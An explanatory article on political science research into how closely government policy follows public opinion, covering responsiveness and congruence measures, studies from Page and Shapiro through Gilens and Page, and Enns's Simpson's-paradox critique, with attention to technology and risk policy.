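# Public opinion and public policy: how far governments respond to mass attitudes on technology and risk

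## What it means for policy to follow public opinion

Public opinion is what people think about the questions their government decides, and it is usually measured with surveys. Researchers who study opinion and policy examine how often governments do what their citizens want, and for which citizens. Modern research on this began in the United States in 1963, when Warren Miller and Donald Stokes compared the votes of 116 members of Congress with the views of people in their districts on social welfare, foreign policy and civil rights. Researchers have since made similar comparisons for other countries, for US states and cities, and for changes over decades.

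Most scholars find that public opinion and policy go together to some degree, but they disagree about how closely and why. Part of the disagreement is about words, because they use "responsive" and "representative" for several different facts, and a government can do well on one and badly on another. Technology and risk are a hard case for the idea that policy follows opinion, because the questions are technical, most people pay attention to them only now and then, and expert bodies make many of the decisions.

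### Positions, priorities and policies

Officials' positions, priorities and policies can each match public opinion. Positions are what officials favour in speeches, manifestos and votes. Priorities are the subjects they spend time on, as shown by hearings and bills. Policies are the laws, rules and spending in force.

Suppose most people in a country want stricter inspection of chemical plants. A legislature whose members mostly say they agree shares the public's position, and if it holds ten hearings on chemical safety, it shares the public's priority as well. Neither by itself changes how plants are inspected, since the bill can die in committee or the hearings can lead to a law that loosens the rules. To show that people get what they want, researchers have to compare public opinion with policy. Much of the research compares positions instead, because votes in a legislature are on record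 and easy to count.

Christopher Wlezien's *On Policy Responsiveness* (2026) divides policy into the decisions governments make, the outputs that implement them, and the outcomes in the world. Outputs and outcomes are closely linked where governments control most of what happens, as with access to abortion, but much less so in the case of the economy. A voter who wants fewer chemical accidents may get a law and inspectors to enforce it without any drop in accidents.

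Political scientists call the importance of an issue to the public, compared with other issues, its salience. Surveys usually measure it by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country and counting the share who name each one. This measure is crude. If 45 percent name the economy, the public does not necessarily want legislators to spend 45 percent of their time on it, and people still expect the government to maintain the roads even if nobody names transport. People may also care a great deal about an issue but not mention it because it is not currently a problem. Because salience is relative, nuclear safety can become less salient during a recession even if nobody's views on it have changed.

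Salience is separate from opinion. Someone can hold a firm view on food labelling and never let it affect their vote.

### The equation and a worked example

The standard way to compare policy with opinion is to draw a line through a set of points. Take several countries (or states, or years), put what each public wants and what each government supplies on the same scale, and write:

policy = a + B × preference + error

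"Preference" here usually means that of the median citizen, the person in the middle if everyone lined up from wanting the least policy to wanting the most. B is the slope, or how much more policy a country gets, on average, when its public wants one unit more. The intercept, a, is the level of policy the line predicts for a public that wants none. The error covers everything else that moves policy, such as budgets, courts, parties and lobbying. Smaller errors mean a better fit, which researchers often report as R², the share of the variation in policy that the line accounts for. Perfect representation would need a slope of 1, an intercept of 0 and no error.

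Suppose three countries are scored from 0 to 100 on how strictly they regulate a technology. Their publics want scores of 20, 50 and 80, and the actual scores are 35, 50 and 65. Policy rises 15 points for every 30-point rise in what the public wants, so the slope is 0.5. The intercept is 50 − 0.5 × 50 = 25. Every country is on the line (25 + 0.5 × 20 = 35, and so on), so R² is 1.

Yet only the middle public, which wants 50, gets what it wants. The public that wants 20 gets 15 points too much regulation, and the public that wants 80 gets 15 points too little. Comparing averages would not reveal this, because the average policy and the average preference are both 50. Governments overshoot by the full intercept of 25 only when the public wants no regulation at all. Because the slope is less than 1, the overshoot shrinks as demand rises and becomes a shortfall above 50.

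Two more invented patterns, for the same three publics, show why all three numbers matter.

| Pattern | Wants 20, gets | Wants 50, gets | Wants 80, gets | Slope | Intercept | R² | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damped | 35 | 50 | 65 | 0.5 | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| Shifted | 30 | 60 | 90 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Erratic | 30 | 30 | 90 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

In the shifted pattern, policy rises one point for each one-point rise in public demand, but it is 10 points higher than the public wants under every government. In the erratic pattern, the slope and intercept are both ideal, but no government's policy matches what its public wants.

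Real data of this kind are scarce, because survey organisations seldom ask people how much of a policy they want. Few people could name a figure for the defence budget, so pollsters ask instead whether they support a particular proposal, or whether they want more or less than the government now provides (their relative preference). The minimum wage is an exception, since people can answer in dollars. In *Responsiveness without Representation*, Simonovits, Guess and Nagler (2019) estimated the minimum wage that residents of each US state wanted and compared it with the legal minimum. States where people wanted a higher minimum wage tended to have one. But the legal minimum was lower than residents wanted in every state, by about two dollars on average. This is closest to the shifted pattern, with policy shifted downwards.

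### Responsiveness, congruence and majority congruence

Responsiveness is the association between public support for a policy and the likelihood or size of that policy. It is the slope in an equation that predicts policy from opinion. Congruence is an exact match between the policy the public wants and the policy it gets. Majority congruence is a weaker standard, which requires only that a policy be in force if more than half the public supports it.

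The majority test is popular because it requires only a question about support, but it has two weaknesses. First, more than one policy can command a majority. People who tell a pollster they support a $12 minimum wage may prefer $15, or $11, so a government can pass the test without adopting the policy people most want. Second, the scores need a baseline. Matsusaka (2010), in *Popular Control of Public Policy*, found that US states had chosen the majority's side 59 percent of the time on ten prominent issues, compared with the 50 percent expected from tossing a coin.

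Policy can be highly responsive to public opinion and still have poor congruence with the majority. Lax and Phillips (2012), in *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, found both across 39 policies in the US states, where policy matched majority opinion only half the time. This can happen if, for example, support for a law ranges from 55 percent in one state to 75 percent in another, and states adopt it only once support passes 65 percent. Adoption then rises steeply with support, but states below the threshold lack a law that most of their people want.

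A government can respond fully to a change in public opinion without bringing policy any closer to what the public wants. The economist John Matsusaka gives an example in *“Congruence” and “Responsiveness” in the Study of Representation* (2025). The minimum wage is $11 and people want $10, but then they change their minds and want $11. A perfectly responsive government raises the wage by a dollar to $12, which is still a dollar more than people want. A government that ignores the change leaves the wage at $11, which is now what people want.

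Legislators can respond strongly to differences in opinion between districts and still often vote against their own district's majority. Matsusaka examined 4,192 votes by state legislators on 33 laws that citizens later challenged in referendums, using the referendum returns to measure each district's opinion on the same law. Legislators voted with their district's majority 66 percent of the time. For each law in each chamber, Matsusaka also calculated a slope, which measures how much more likely a yes vote became as support in the district rose. The slopes accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in how often legislators matched their districts. In 2003 California's senators matched their districts every time, with a slope of 3.93. On a 1999 insurance law, the slope in the same chamber was steeper, at 4.71, but only 39 percent of the votes matched.

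Slopes from a single chamber's vote on a single law are noisy, and noise alone would weaken any relationship between the slope and how often legislators match their districts. But the mismatch remains when Matsusaka pools the votes. Legislators matched their districts on 79.6 percent of votes on laws that voters later upheld and on 48.8 percent of votes on laws that voters repealed. The slope was steeper for the repealed laws, even though legislators represented voters less well on them. Measuring whether government adjusts when opinion moves still requires a slope, but a steep slope is not evidence that people have the policies they asked for.

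### Two routes to a match

*Dynamic Representation* (Stimson, MacKuen and Erikson, 1995) describes two ways that opinion and policy can move together. Voters may change who governs, and the new officials bring new policies. Or officials already in office may notice that opinion is moving, work out how it could hurt them at the next election, and adjust in time, which the paper calls rational anticipation.

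If voters elect officials who share their convictions, those officials can match policy to public opinion by following their own views, without looking at a poll. The match will last as long as officials and voters continue to think alike. Officials can also respond to opinion between elections by anticipating how voters will react, but they must watch opinion and fear the consequences of ignoring it.

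Matsusaka's *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?* (2025) uses the same referendum votes to compare two ways voters might get the policies they want, by electing like-minded legislators or by making legislators fear losing their seats. When a legislator's ideology conflicted with the view of the district's majority, the legislator voted with ideology 72 percent of the time. Legislators in competitive seats were no more likely to vote with the district, and neither were those who could run again or whose votes came amid heavy media attention. This is fairly strong evidence that, on individual votes, representation depends more on electing like-minded legislators than on the threat of defeat.

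I would not stretch it much further, though.

The study's two ideological groups are almost the same as the two parties, so party discipline may account for some of the 72 percent, although Matsusaka found only modest and fragile signs of it. The voting record also leaves out bills that leaders kept off the floor because they feared the reaction, and anticipation may have much of its effect on those bills. If a technology did not exist at the last election, voters could not have chosen legislators for their views on it, so any match must come from a broader outlook that they share, such as trust or distrust of business.

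### Why a correlation may mislead

A correlation between opinion and policy does not show that opinion caused the policy. Leaders may instead have persuaded the public to want what they already intended to do, or people may have come to approve of whatever arrangement they live under. Opinion and policy may also have a common cause. After an explosion at a chemical plant, voters and ministers see the same pictures, and both may want tighter rules without influencing each other. An industry can also influence both by advertising to the public while it lobbies the ministry, and some groups can afford far more of this than others.

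Researchers cannot assign opinions to countries at random, so they look at timing. Studies that follow opinion and policy over time tend to find that opinion moves first, and they find little sign that future policy changes predict current changes in opinion. Demand for more of a policy also often falls once government supplies it, a pattern known as the thermostatic model, whereas successful persuasion should raise demand.

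When opinion changes before policy, that is good evidence against the simplest account, in which leaders lead and the public follows. It is much weaker evidence against the possibility that the same event caused both changes. If an explosion shifts opinion within a week and legislation takes a year, opinion will change first whether or not any legislator looked at a poll.

### Whether policy should follow opinion

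All these measures rest on the assumption that officials ought to do what the public wants, which has long been disputed. On the delegate view, in the words of the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, a representative "must vote as a majority of his constituents would". On the trustee view, voters choose representatives for their judgement, and representatives should use it even when the voters disagree. The trustee view has an obvious appeal for technical risks, since few voters have read a reactor's safety assessment. Supporters of the delegate view can reply that the people who live beside the reactor have some claim to decide how much risk they will bear. Congruence scores are based on the delegate view, so a trustee who defies the district for excellent reasons counts as a failure.

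Sabl (2015), in *The Two Cultures of Democratic Theory*, found academics divided over whether responsiveness to public opinion is the right standard for judging democracies. Empirical researchers, especially those who study the United States, often treat it as the main sign of a healthy democracy and cite "democratic theory" as their authority. Almost all democratic theorists reject this standard. Sabl thinks the empirical researchers should defend it instead of assuming it, and that theorists should worry more about evidence that the median voter has little independent effect on policy.

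Scudder and Grillos (2026), replying to Wlezien's essay, point out that citizens disagree, so a policy that responds to some of them will disappoint others. If a nearly unanimous public wanted to strip a minority of its political rights, a government that did so would score very well on responsiveness. Scudder and Grillos would also judge governments on whether their procedures are fair and whether officials show "uptake", meaning real consideration of what people tell them. They cite experimental evidence that Americans respond as favourably to being heard as to getting the policy they want. A government could abuse that standard by listening to everyone and changing nothing. Scudder and Grillos accept that outcomes that consistently conflict with public opinion, or with the opinion of one minority, are a sign that the procedures may not be fair.

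*A forum on representation and responsiveness in public policy* (Ryan 2026) reports that Wlezien concludes there is a "surprising amount of congruence" between what people want and what they get. Scudder and Grillos also ask what that amount should be compared with. Zero is the wrong benchmark, because officials and citizens would agree about some things even if officials never listened, and a perfect match is not clearly desirable. They recommend comparing congruence across countries, periods, issues and groups.

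## How often policy follows opinion

In most published counts, policy follows public opinion between half and three-quarters of the time. Much of the variation arises because researchers define "following" differently and count different issues. The longest series are from the United States because pollsters there have asked about national policy since the 1930s.

### Early counts of national policy

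Page and Shapiro (1983), in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, compared changes in opinion with changes in policy. They found 609 questions that pollsters had asked more than once in US surveys from 1935 to 1979. The answers shifted by six percentage points or more on 357 occasions. For each shift, they checked whether policy had also moved, up to a year after the later poll, and in which direction. Gilens (2012), in *Affluence and Influence*, illustrates the method by asking whether spending on space exploration falls when support for it falls over some period.

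Policy moved the same way as opinion in 153 cases, the opposite way in 78, and not at all in 120. The remaining six were unclear. So when policy moved, it went the same way as opinion 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the direction were random. Across all 357 cases, the figure is 43 percent. Comparing directions is a much looser test than requiring an exact match, because it ignores the size of the change. If the public wanted to halve spending on space and Congress cut it by 1 percent, policy would still count as having moved the same way as opinion.

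Opinion and policy agreed most closely on salient issues where opinion had changed a lot and the change lasted. Page and Shapiro concluded that opinion was often a direct cause of policy and affected policy more than policy affected opinion. But they warned against assuming that all of American politics is responsive to opinion.

Alan Monroe measured majority congruence, or how often policy matches what the majority wants, in *Consistency between Public Preferences and National Policy Decisions* (1979) and *Public Opinion and Public Policy, 1980–1993* (1998). He compared polls on whether the federal government should change a policy with what the government then did. Policy matched the majority's preference in 63 percent of cases from 1960 to 1979, and in 55 percent of more than 500 cases from 1980 to 1993. Majorities that wanted to keep a policy got their way more often than majorities that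 wanted to change one.

The two methods can give opposite results for the same government. Suppose support for banning a pesticide falls from 80 to 70 percent, and the government slightly loosens its rules on spraying. This would count as a success under Page and Shapiro's method, because opinion and policy moved in the same direction, but as a failure under Monroe's, because 70 percent still want a ban and there is none.

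### Burstein's review of 30 studies

Two decades after Page and Shapiro, the sociologist Paul Burstein reviewed 30 studies drawn from major journals and earlier literature reviews (*The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy*, 2003). He coded each estimate of opinion's effect by whether it was statistically significant, meaning too large to be likely by chance. Where a study gave enough detail, he also coded whether the effect was large enough to matter for policy.

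Opinion affected policy in about three-quarters of the estimates. The effect was substantial in at least a third of them, and Burstein thought the true share was probably a good deal higher, because many researchers reported that an effect was significant without discussing its size.

Burstein's review addressed five questions about how public opinion affects policy. Burstein found that opinion had a substantial impact, and that the impact was greater when people cared more about the issue. It remained strong even when researchers took interest groups, social movements, parties and elites into account. Responsiveness did not seem to have changed significantly over time. Burstein concluded that these findings could not be generalised very far, because the research concentrated on the United States and on a small number of issues.

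The three-quarters figure is a share of statistical estimates, so it does not mean that governments do what the public wants on three issues out of four. An estimate can be statistically significant even when policy responds only weakly to opinion and most majorities do not get the policy they want. Journals also tend to prefer studies that find an effect, which biases any tally of published results towards finding one. The findings on salience and organised groups rest on less evidence than the three-quarters figure, because many researchers had not measured either.

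### Why the estimates may be too high

*Why Estimates of the Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy Are Too High* (Burstein, 2006) argues that the whole literature overstates how closely policy follows opinion, because researchers can study only the issues that pollsters have asked about. Pollsters mostly ask about issues that are already prominent. Voters are most likely to notice what officials do on those issues, so policy should follow opinion more closely there than elsewhere.

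Suppose officials follow opinion on 70 of the 100 issues that pollsters cover and on 500 of the 1,000 issues that pollsters don't cover. A researcher who relies on polls would overstate how often policy follows opinion, reporting a rate of 70 percent when the rate across all 1,100 issues is 52 percent.

The remedy is to choose the issues first and look for polls afterwards. In *American Public Opinion, Advocacy, and Policy in Congress* (2014), Burstein did this with a random sample of 60 policy proposals from the 1989–1990 Congress, the first such sample in the field. He recorded how salient each proposal was, whether any opinion data existed, and whether Congress enacted it. He found that people could get their way, but chiefly on the few issues they had noticed.

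On most of the other issues, Burstein found too little political activity of any kind, including by organised interests, to matter much. Members of Congress introduce thousands of bills between elections, and most lapse without a fight. Burstein suggests that politics may be more a struggle for attention than a battle between the public and organised interests.

One drawback of a random sample is that it gives a minor bill the same weight as a major one. If people get their way on the 50 questions they care about and have no view on thousands of others, a low average across all of them is a weak criticism of government. A low average matters more when an obscure decision turns out to have large consequences, as decisions about safety standards sometimes do.

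Barabas (2016), in *Democracy's Denominator*, found a bleaker result with a larger sample. The title refers to the number of issues researchers divide by when they calculate a success rate. Barabas started with hundreds of issues on the US national agenda between 1947 and 2000, then looked for matching polls. Opinion was mostly unrelated to what the government did. On highly salient issues that drew media attention, the relationship was negative, so more popular proposals were less likely to become policy.

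Barabas then reexamined published work and confirmed that a study's findings depend on whether it starts with surveys and looks for later policy or starts with the legislative agenda and looks for surveys. Often no survey had asked about the specific options officials were considering.

The negative result contradicts Burstein's conclusion about salience, and there is some reason to doubt it. Issues that everyone agrees on may be settled quickly and leave the agenda, while popular proposals blocked by a powerful group can stay in the news for years. A sample drawn from the agenda would then contain too many blocked proposals, and they would be its most prominent ones. That could produce a negative association even in a system that usually gives the public what it wants. The sampling problem therefore has no clean solution, because polls over-represent issues where opinion is likely to affect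 policy, and agendas may over-represent issues where it has failed to affect policy.

### The American states

Researchers can compare how different publics view the same issue by looking across the 50 states. This used to be difficult because state-level data were scarce, and a national poll of 1,500 people may include only a handful from Wyoming. Lax and Phillips estimated how opinion varies with people's demographic traits and their state, then weighted the estimates by the number of each type of person in each state. This produced estimates of public support for 39 policies in every state, across eight areas that include abortion, law enforcement, health care and education.

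Lax and Phillips found that policy was highly responsive to opinion but matched the majority only half the time. The responsiveness held up when they controlled for other influences. How often policy fell short of matching the majority depended most on how salient the issue was, whether legislators faced term limits, and how professional the legislature was, meaning how long it sat and how well it paid and staffed its members. Policy also responded too strongly to a state's general ideology and party balance, so liberal states tended to have laws more liberal than their residents wanted, and conservative states tended to have laws more conservative than their residents wanted.

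Caughey and Warshaw (2018), in *Policy Preferences and Policy Change*, scored the public and the policies of each American state from conservative to liberal between 1936 and 2014, separately for economic and social issues. Opinion predicted later changes in policy on both kinds of issue. Policy moved slowly, and large shifts built up from small adjustments over many years. Responsiveness has grown over time and is stronger outside the South, as MIT News reported. O'Connell's summary, *Dynamic Responsiveness in the American States, 1936 to 2014*, reports little consistent evidence that direct democracy, term limits or limits on campaign finance improve responsiveness.

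Growing responsiveness does not show that people are now more likely to have the policies they want. Matsusaka (2024) criticises the common practice of estimating separate slopes for two periods or two groups of states and concluding that the steeper slope means better representation. Caughey and Warshaw's scores also summarise many policies, so they cannot show whether any particular law has majority support.

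Their work complicates one conclusion from the previous section. Changes in which party governed explained only a fraction of the response to opinion, and Caughey and Warshaw infer that officials already in office did much of the adapting. In Matsusaka's referendum data, by contrast, legislators followed their own ideology when it conflicted with their district's views. Both findings can be right, because a legislator may refuse to follow voters on one contested bill and still, over ten years, stop proposing measures that voters have turned against.

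### European evidence

European researchers have used both main designs, following proposals over time and comparing countries at one moment. Toshkov, Mäder and Rasmussen (2018), in *Party government and policy responsiveness*, took 306 proposals from national opinion polls in Denmark, Germany and the UK and checked whether the government adopted each one within four years. Greater public support made adoption more likely and quicker, but the effect was fairly small.

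Toshkov and colleagues found that opinion had about the same effect in the three countries, with no sign that coalition governments responded less than single-party governments. They had expected coalitions to respond less because coalition partners must bargain and voters cannot easily tell which party to blame. They also found that popularity can help a proposal that conflicts with the government's own outlook, but that a proposal the government already likes does not need it.

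Rasmussen, Reher and Toshkov (2019), in *The Opinion–Policy Nexus in Europe and the Role of Political Institutions*, compared 31 European democracies on 20 issues. They found a strong association between how much a country's public supported a policy and whether the country had it.

The difference in strength probably reflects the study designs. A comparison between countries captures decades of adjustment between publics and governments, including cases where people came to like the laws they grew up with, while the four-year window captures only recent decisions. If Caughey and Warshaw are right that responsiveness accumulates slowly, four years will miss much of it.

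Nearly all of these results are correlations. A few researchers have tried to isolate the effect of opinion with an instrument, something that affects policy only by changing opinion. *The impact of public opinion on voting and policymaking* (Ahrens, 2024) reports that studies using political institutions and voter demographics as instruments suggest that opinion does affect policy. But political institutions plainly affect policy in other ways too, which weakens this evidence. Ahrens accepts that there is considerable support for a causal effect, but does not think researchers have ruled out that policy shapes opinion or that something else shapes both.

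### A steep slope and a coin-flip record

Matsusaka (2025) notes that several direct counts for the US states agree with Lax and Phillips that policy sides with the majority about half the time. That rate is compatible with a strong slope, as the earlier example of a 65 percent threshold showed. The match rate can also vary while the slope stays the same. In another invented example, two legislatures each consider 100 proposals, 20 at each of five levels of public support.

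| Public support | Proposals | Adopted by the cautious legislature | Adopted by the readier legislature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 20 | 2 | 8 |
| 55% | 20 | 5 | 11 |
| 65% | 20 | 8 | 14 |
| 75% | 20 | 11 | 17 |
| 85% | 20 | 14 | 20 |

The slope is the same in both legislatures, with ten more points of support bringing three more adoptions. But the cautious legislature agrees with the majority on only 56 proposals, adopting 38 popular ones and rejecting 18 unpopular ones, while the readier legislature agrees on 74. Of the 44 proposals on which the cautious legislature disagrees with the majority, 42 are popular ones that it did not adopt.

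Political scientists call this pattern status quo bias, the tendency of existing policy to survive even when most people want to change it. The slope measures whether popularity helps a proposal, but how much support it needs depends on status quo bias.

The US Congress has a record much like the cautious legislature's. *Collective Representation in Congress* (2025) examined 103 issues from 2006 to 2022. The researchers chose the bills first, then wrote survey questions describing what each bill would do, without naming the party behind it. About 20,000 Americans answered in odd years and 60,000 in even years. Writing questions for specific bills avoids one weakness of older studies, which had to match bills with loosely worded media polls. However, the issues were still among the most prominent in Congress.

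Congress did what the majority wanted on 55 percent of the issues. A majority supported 71 percent of the bills, and Congress passed 49 percent. About a third of all the bills were popular but failed, and about a ninth were unpopular but passed, so in roughly three-quarters of the cases where Congress went against the majority, it did so by not passing a popular bill. Of the 43 bills that passed both the House and the Senate, 35 had majority support. Bills that get through Congress are therefore very likely to be popular, though only slightly more than half of popular bills get through.

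Most of the popular bills that failed stalled in the Senate. Of 69 popular bills that needed the approval of both chambers, the House passed 60 and the Senate 37. The Senate never voted on 22 bills that the House had passed, 19 of them popular. The Senate is an unusually strong veto point, a stage at which a person or body can stop a policy, because opponents can prolong debate indefinitely unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. This tactic is known as the filibuster. After 2011, the popular bills that divided the two parties' voters passed only under a budget procedure exempt from the filibuster.

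Policies that were popular nationally almost always had majority support in most states too. This offers little evidence for the common explanation that the Senate's record results from small states having as many senators as large ones.

The same obstacles protect majorities. Of the ten bills that sharply divided the parties and lacked majority support, nine failed. *Collective Representation in Congress* describes this as an underappreciated function of the Senate and notes that the framers wanted a legislature that would resist temporary enthusiasms.

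Match rates also depend on how popular the proposed bills are. The House sided with majority opinion on 77 percent of the 95 bills that needed both chambers, but it would have matched 73 percent of the time by passing every bill. It passed 87 percent of the popular bills and only half of the unpopular ones, which is better evidence that it pays attention to public opinion, or at least shares it.

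The measured size of status quo bias depends on how long researchers wait before checking whether policy has changed. The congressional count treats each two-year Congress separately, so a popular bill that fails in three Congresses and passes in the fourth counts as three failures and one success. Someone who looked only at the law in force at the end would record a single success. Neither method is wrong, but the second leaves out the six years people spent waiting for the law.

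The evidence on whether policy has come to follow opinion more or less often is similarly mixed. Monroe's rate fell after 1980. *Collective Representation in Congress* used data collected by Gilens to extend its series back to 1981 and found that the rate moved between about 40 and 60 percent and was, if anything, higher in the 2000s than in the 1980s. The increase Caughey and Warshaw found is in the slope relating state policy to opinion, so it conflicts with neither result.

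The congressional researchers also disagree with Burstein about issues that nobody polls. Burstein expects that including them would weaken the estimated effect of opinion, while the congressional researchers expect that it would raise the success rate. For example, pollsters rarely ask whether food should carry standard nutrition labels, because a popular law already requires them. Leaving such a law alone counts as a success, and so does ignoring an unpopular idea that no politician wants to sponsor.

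Both could be correct because they measure different things. Settled, popular laws raise the share of policies that match majority opinion, but they don't show whether Congress would respond if opinion changed. Narrow interests may also do well on obscure but contested issues, though the congressional researchers admit that nobody knows how many such issues there are.

### Technology in the samples

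These counts mostly cover standard issues in domestic politics. The state issues include health care, education, crime and abortion, and the congressional issues include taxes, wages, trade, gun control, civil rights and the size of the budget. Caughey and Warshaw's two scales cover economic and social policy, and a rule on reactor safety or data privacy does not fit easily on either.

Responsiveness varies between subjects, so an overall average may be a poor guide to any one of them. In the congressional study, agreement with the majority was most common on economic issues and occurred only 30 percent of the time on foreign policy. The researchers suggest that legislators may act more as trustees in foreign affairs, where decisions require expertise and secret information. Decisions about hazardous technology often require expertise too, so they might show the same pattern. But only about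 ten of the 103 issues concerned foreign policy, so the 30 percent represents about three cases of agreement.

Three of the congressional bills are related to technology and risk. Majorities supported federal funding for stem cell research, a cap-and-trade scheme to limit greenhouse gas emissions, and the Keystone oil pipeline. Congress passed the stem cell funding, but President George W. Bush vetoed it. The House passed the other two bills, but the Senate did not. Three bills are far too few to calculate a success rate, and the public favored restriction only in the case of cap-and-trade.

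Burstein's findings give some reason to expect a weaker link between opinion and policy for technology than the published averages suggest. Most technical rules attract little public attention, and pollsters seldom ask about them before something goes wrong. The effect of status quo bias also depends on the law already in force. Delay leaves a new product on the market if companies may sell it until the legislature forbids it, and keeps it off the market if the law requires approval before sale, as it does for medicines, even when most people want the opposite.

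## Whose opinions count: income groups and organised interests

To find out whose opinions count, researchers have to compare groups that want different things. Counting how often policy matches majority opinion is not enough, because it treats the public as a single group. If well-off people mostly wanted what everyone else wanted, policy would often match the majority's view even if officials listened only to the well-off.

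### Gilens's comparison of income groups

Most of this debate relies on data that the political scientist Martin Gilens collected for *Affluence and Influence* and some earlier articles. Gilens and his assistants gathered 1,779 questions from US national surveys conducted between 1981 and 2002. Each asked whether people favoured a specific change in federal policy. For each question, Gilens estimated support at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income (the poor, the middle and the affluent). The assistants then searched news reports and government records to see whether the change happened within four years.

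Gilens measured responsiveness as a slope, with both support and the chance of adoption on a log-odds scale. A slope of 0 means that support makes no difference to adoption. When support rises from 20 to 80 percent, its odds rise sixteenfold, from 1:4 to 4:1. With a slope of 0.5, the odds of adoption then rise by the square root of 16, so they quadruple.

*How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns 2026) reproduces Gilens's results before disputing them. Across all 1,779 proposals, the coefficient was 0.31 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent. These figures cannot show whom officials were following, because the groups' preferences are so similar. Support among the affluent correlates at 0.94 with support among the middle and at 0.84 with support among the poor. A correlation of 0.94 means that the proposals one group likes most are nearly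 always the ones the other likes most. The correlation would be perfect even if one group's support were 15 points higher on every proposal, so a summary by the polling newsletter Strength In Numbers was wrong to say that the groups agree 94 percent of the time.

Gilens kept only the proposals with a preference gap of at least 10 percentage points. A preference gap is the difference between two groups in their support for the same policy.

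| Groups compared | Proposals kept | Coefficient, lower-income group | Coefficient, affluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor and affluent | 723 | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| Middle and affluent | 322 | −0.01 | 0.47 |

On these proposals, a rise in support from 20 to 80 percent among the poor increased the odds of adoption by about 6 percent, while the same rise among the affluent more than tripled them. Gilens concluded that when the groups disagree, policy follows the affluent and is almost unrelated to what poor or middle-income people want.

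### Adding organised interests

Gilens and Page, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), put organised interests into the same analysis. They took the groups on *Fortune* magazine's lists of the most powerful lobbies, added ten industries that spent heavily on lobbying, and recorded where each stood on each proposal. Their score for a proposal is

alignment = ln(groups in favour + 1) − ln(groups opposed + 1)

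where a group with a mild preference counts as half. The logarithm makes the step from one group to two matter more than the step from ten to eleven.

Each set of preferences predicts policy when it is the only one in the model. When all three compete, the middle's coefficient nearly disappears.

| Predictor | Coefficient alone | Coefficient with the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Middle-income citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
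| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Organised interests | 0.59 | 0.56 |

With affluent opinion and organised groups' positions held neutral, a proposal had about a 30 percent chance of adoption whether few or most middle-income people favoured it. With the other factors again held neutral, its chance rose from 18 to 45 percent as support among the affluent went from one in five to four in five, and was 47 percent when five groups strongly supported it, compared with 16 percent when five strongly opposed it. However, the three factors together explain only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes, so adoption depends mostly on factors outside the model.

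Business groups had nearly twice the effect of mass-based groups such as unions and the pensioners' organisation AARP (0.43 against 0.24). Gilens and Page attribute this to the number of groups involved, since individual groups of each kind had about equal influence but roughly twice as many business groups took part in the average issue. Neither kind represents the public well. The positions of mass-based groups correlate at only 0.12 with the preferences of middle-income citizens, and those of business groups at −0.10.

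Organised interests also put much of their effort into blocking change. Most groups were opposed on 55 percent of the 1,357 proposals on which any group took a side, and in favour on 36 percent. This opposition adds to the status quo bias already visible in Congress's record. Even when 80 percent of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43 percent of the time.

### Winning and having influence

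Gilens and Page accept that ordinary citizens often get the policies they want, because the affluent usually want them too. They call this "democracy by coincidence" and consider it a poor substitute for actual democracy, since ordinary citizens would lose whenever the affluent disagreed with them.

Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), argued that policy ends up about where it would if officials represented middle-income people and ignored the affluent. Even where the two groups differ in how strongly they support a policy, the policies most popular with one tend to be the most popular with the other. Gilens, in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* (2015), replied that large disparities in influence remain. The two were partly addressing different questions, Enns whether middle-income people get acceptable policies and Gilens whether their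 opinions have any effect.

Bashir (2015) found that average Americans got their way about as often as elites when the two disagreed. This counts against the idea that the affluent always win, but it is weak evidence of influence. Most proposals fail, so when two groups disagree, the one that opposes change usually wins. If each group opposed change about equally often, they would win about equally often even if officials listened to neither.

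Bashir also used simulations to argue that the model in *Testing Theories of American Politics* badly underestimates the influence of middle-income people. Gilens (2016) defended the estimates in *Simulating representation*, reporting among other things that resampling the data gave almost the same margins of error. Gilens and Page also answered their critics that year on the political science site Good Authority. Their conclusion remained the standard citation for another decade.

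### Simpson's paradox

In a 2026 article, Enns criticises the filter that keeps only proposals with a preference gap. The problem is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each part of a dataset disappears or reverses when the parts are combined.

In this invented example, the affluent like proposals A and B more than the poor do, and C and D less.

| Proposal | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Chance of adoption |
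|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| C | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| D | 70% | 50% | 50% |

B is 20 points more popular with the poor than A, and its chance of adoption is 20 points higher. The same is true of D compared with C. Across all four, though, the opinions of the poor seem not to matter. The chance of adoption is 50 percent for A, which 30 percent of the poor favour, 50 percent on average for B and C, which half favour, and 50 percent for D, which 70 percent favour. Meanwhile, the chance of adoption rises point for point with support among the affluent. It doesn't rise with support among the poor because C and D, which the poor like better on average, start from a lower baseline than A and B.

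Gilens's filter makes this pattern worse in two ways. It removes the proposals on which the groups roughly agree, where greater support among the poor does go with a greater chance of adoption. It also separates the two kinds of proposal at the extremes of support among the poor. A proposal that only 5 percent of the poor favour can pass the filter only if the affluent like it better, so the proposals left at that end are all like A and B. A proposal that 95 percent of the poor favour can pass only if the affluent like it less, so the proposals left at that end are all like C and D.

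In the real data, proposals that the affluent like better than the poor do are also more likely to become policy at any given level of support. This raises the combined line for the poor where their support is low and lowers it where their support is high, which cancels its upward slope. The effect is reversed for the affluent and makes their line too steep.

### How the results change

Enns tested this explanation first with simulated data. He created 1,000 artificial datasets with the same averages, ranges and correlations as Gilens's, and the same higher baseline for proposals that the affluent like better. In these datasets both groups had the same influence, with a coefficient of 0.164 each. Gilens's method gave −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, almost the same as the 0.02 and 0.46 it gives with the real data. The method can therefore make officials appear to ignore the poor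 even when both groups have equal influence.

Enns then returned to the 723 real proposals and added a variable for whether the affluent or the poor liked the proposal better, which gives the two kinds of proposal separate baselines. The coefficient rose from 0.02 to 0.33 for the poor and fell from 0.46 to 0.31 for the affluent. In this model, a rise in support from 20 to 80 percent among the poor multiplies the odds of adoption by about 2.5.

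As a further check, Enns discarded proposals until the two kinds had the same spread of support. The coefficient for the poor was then 0.44.
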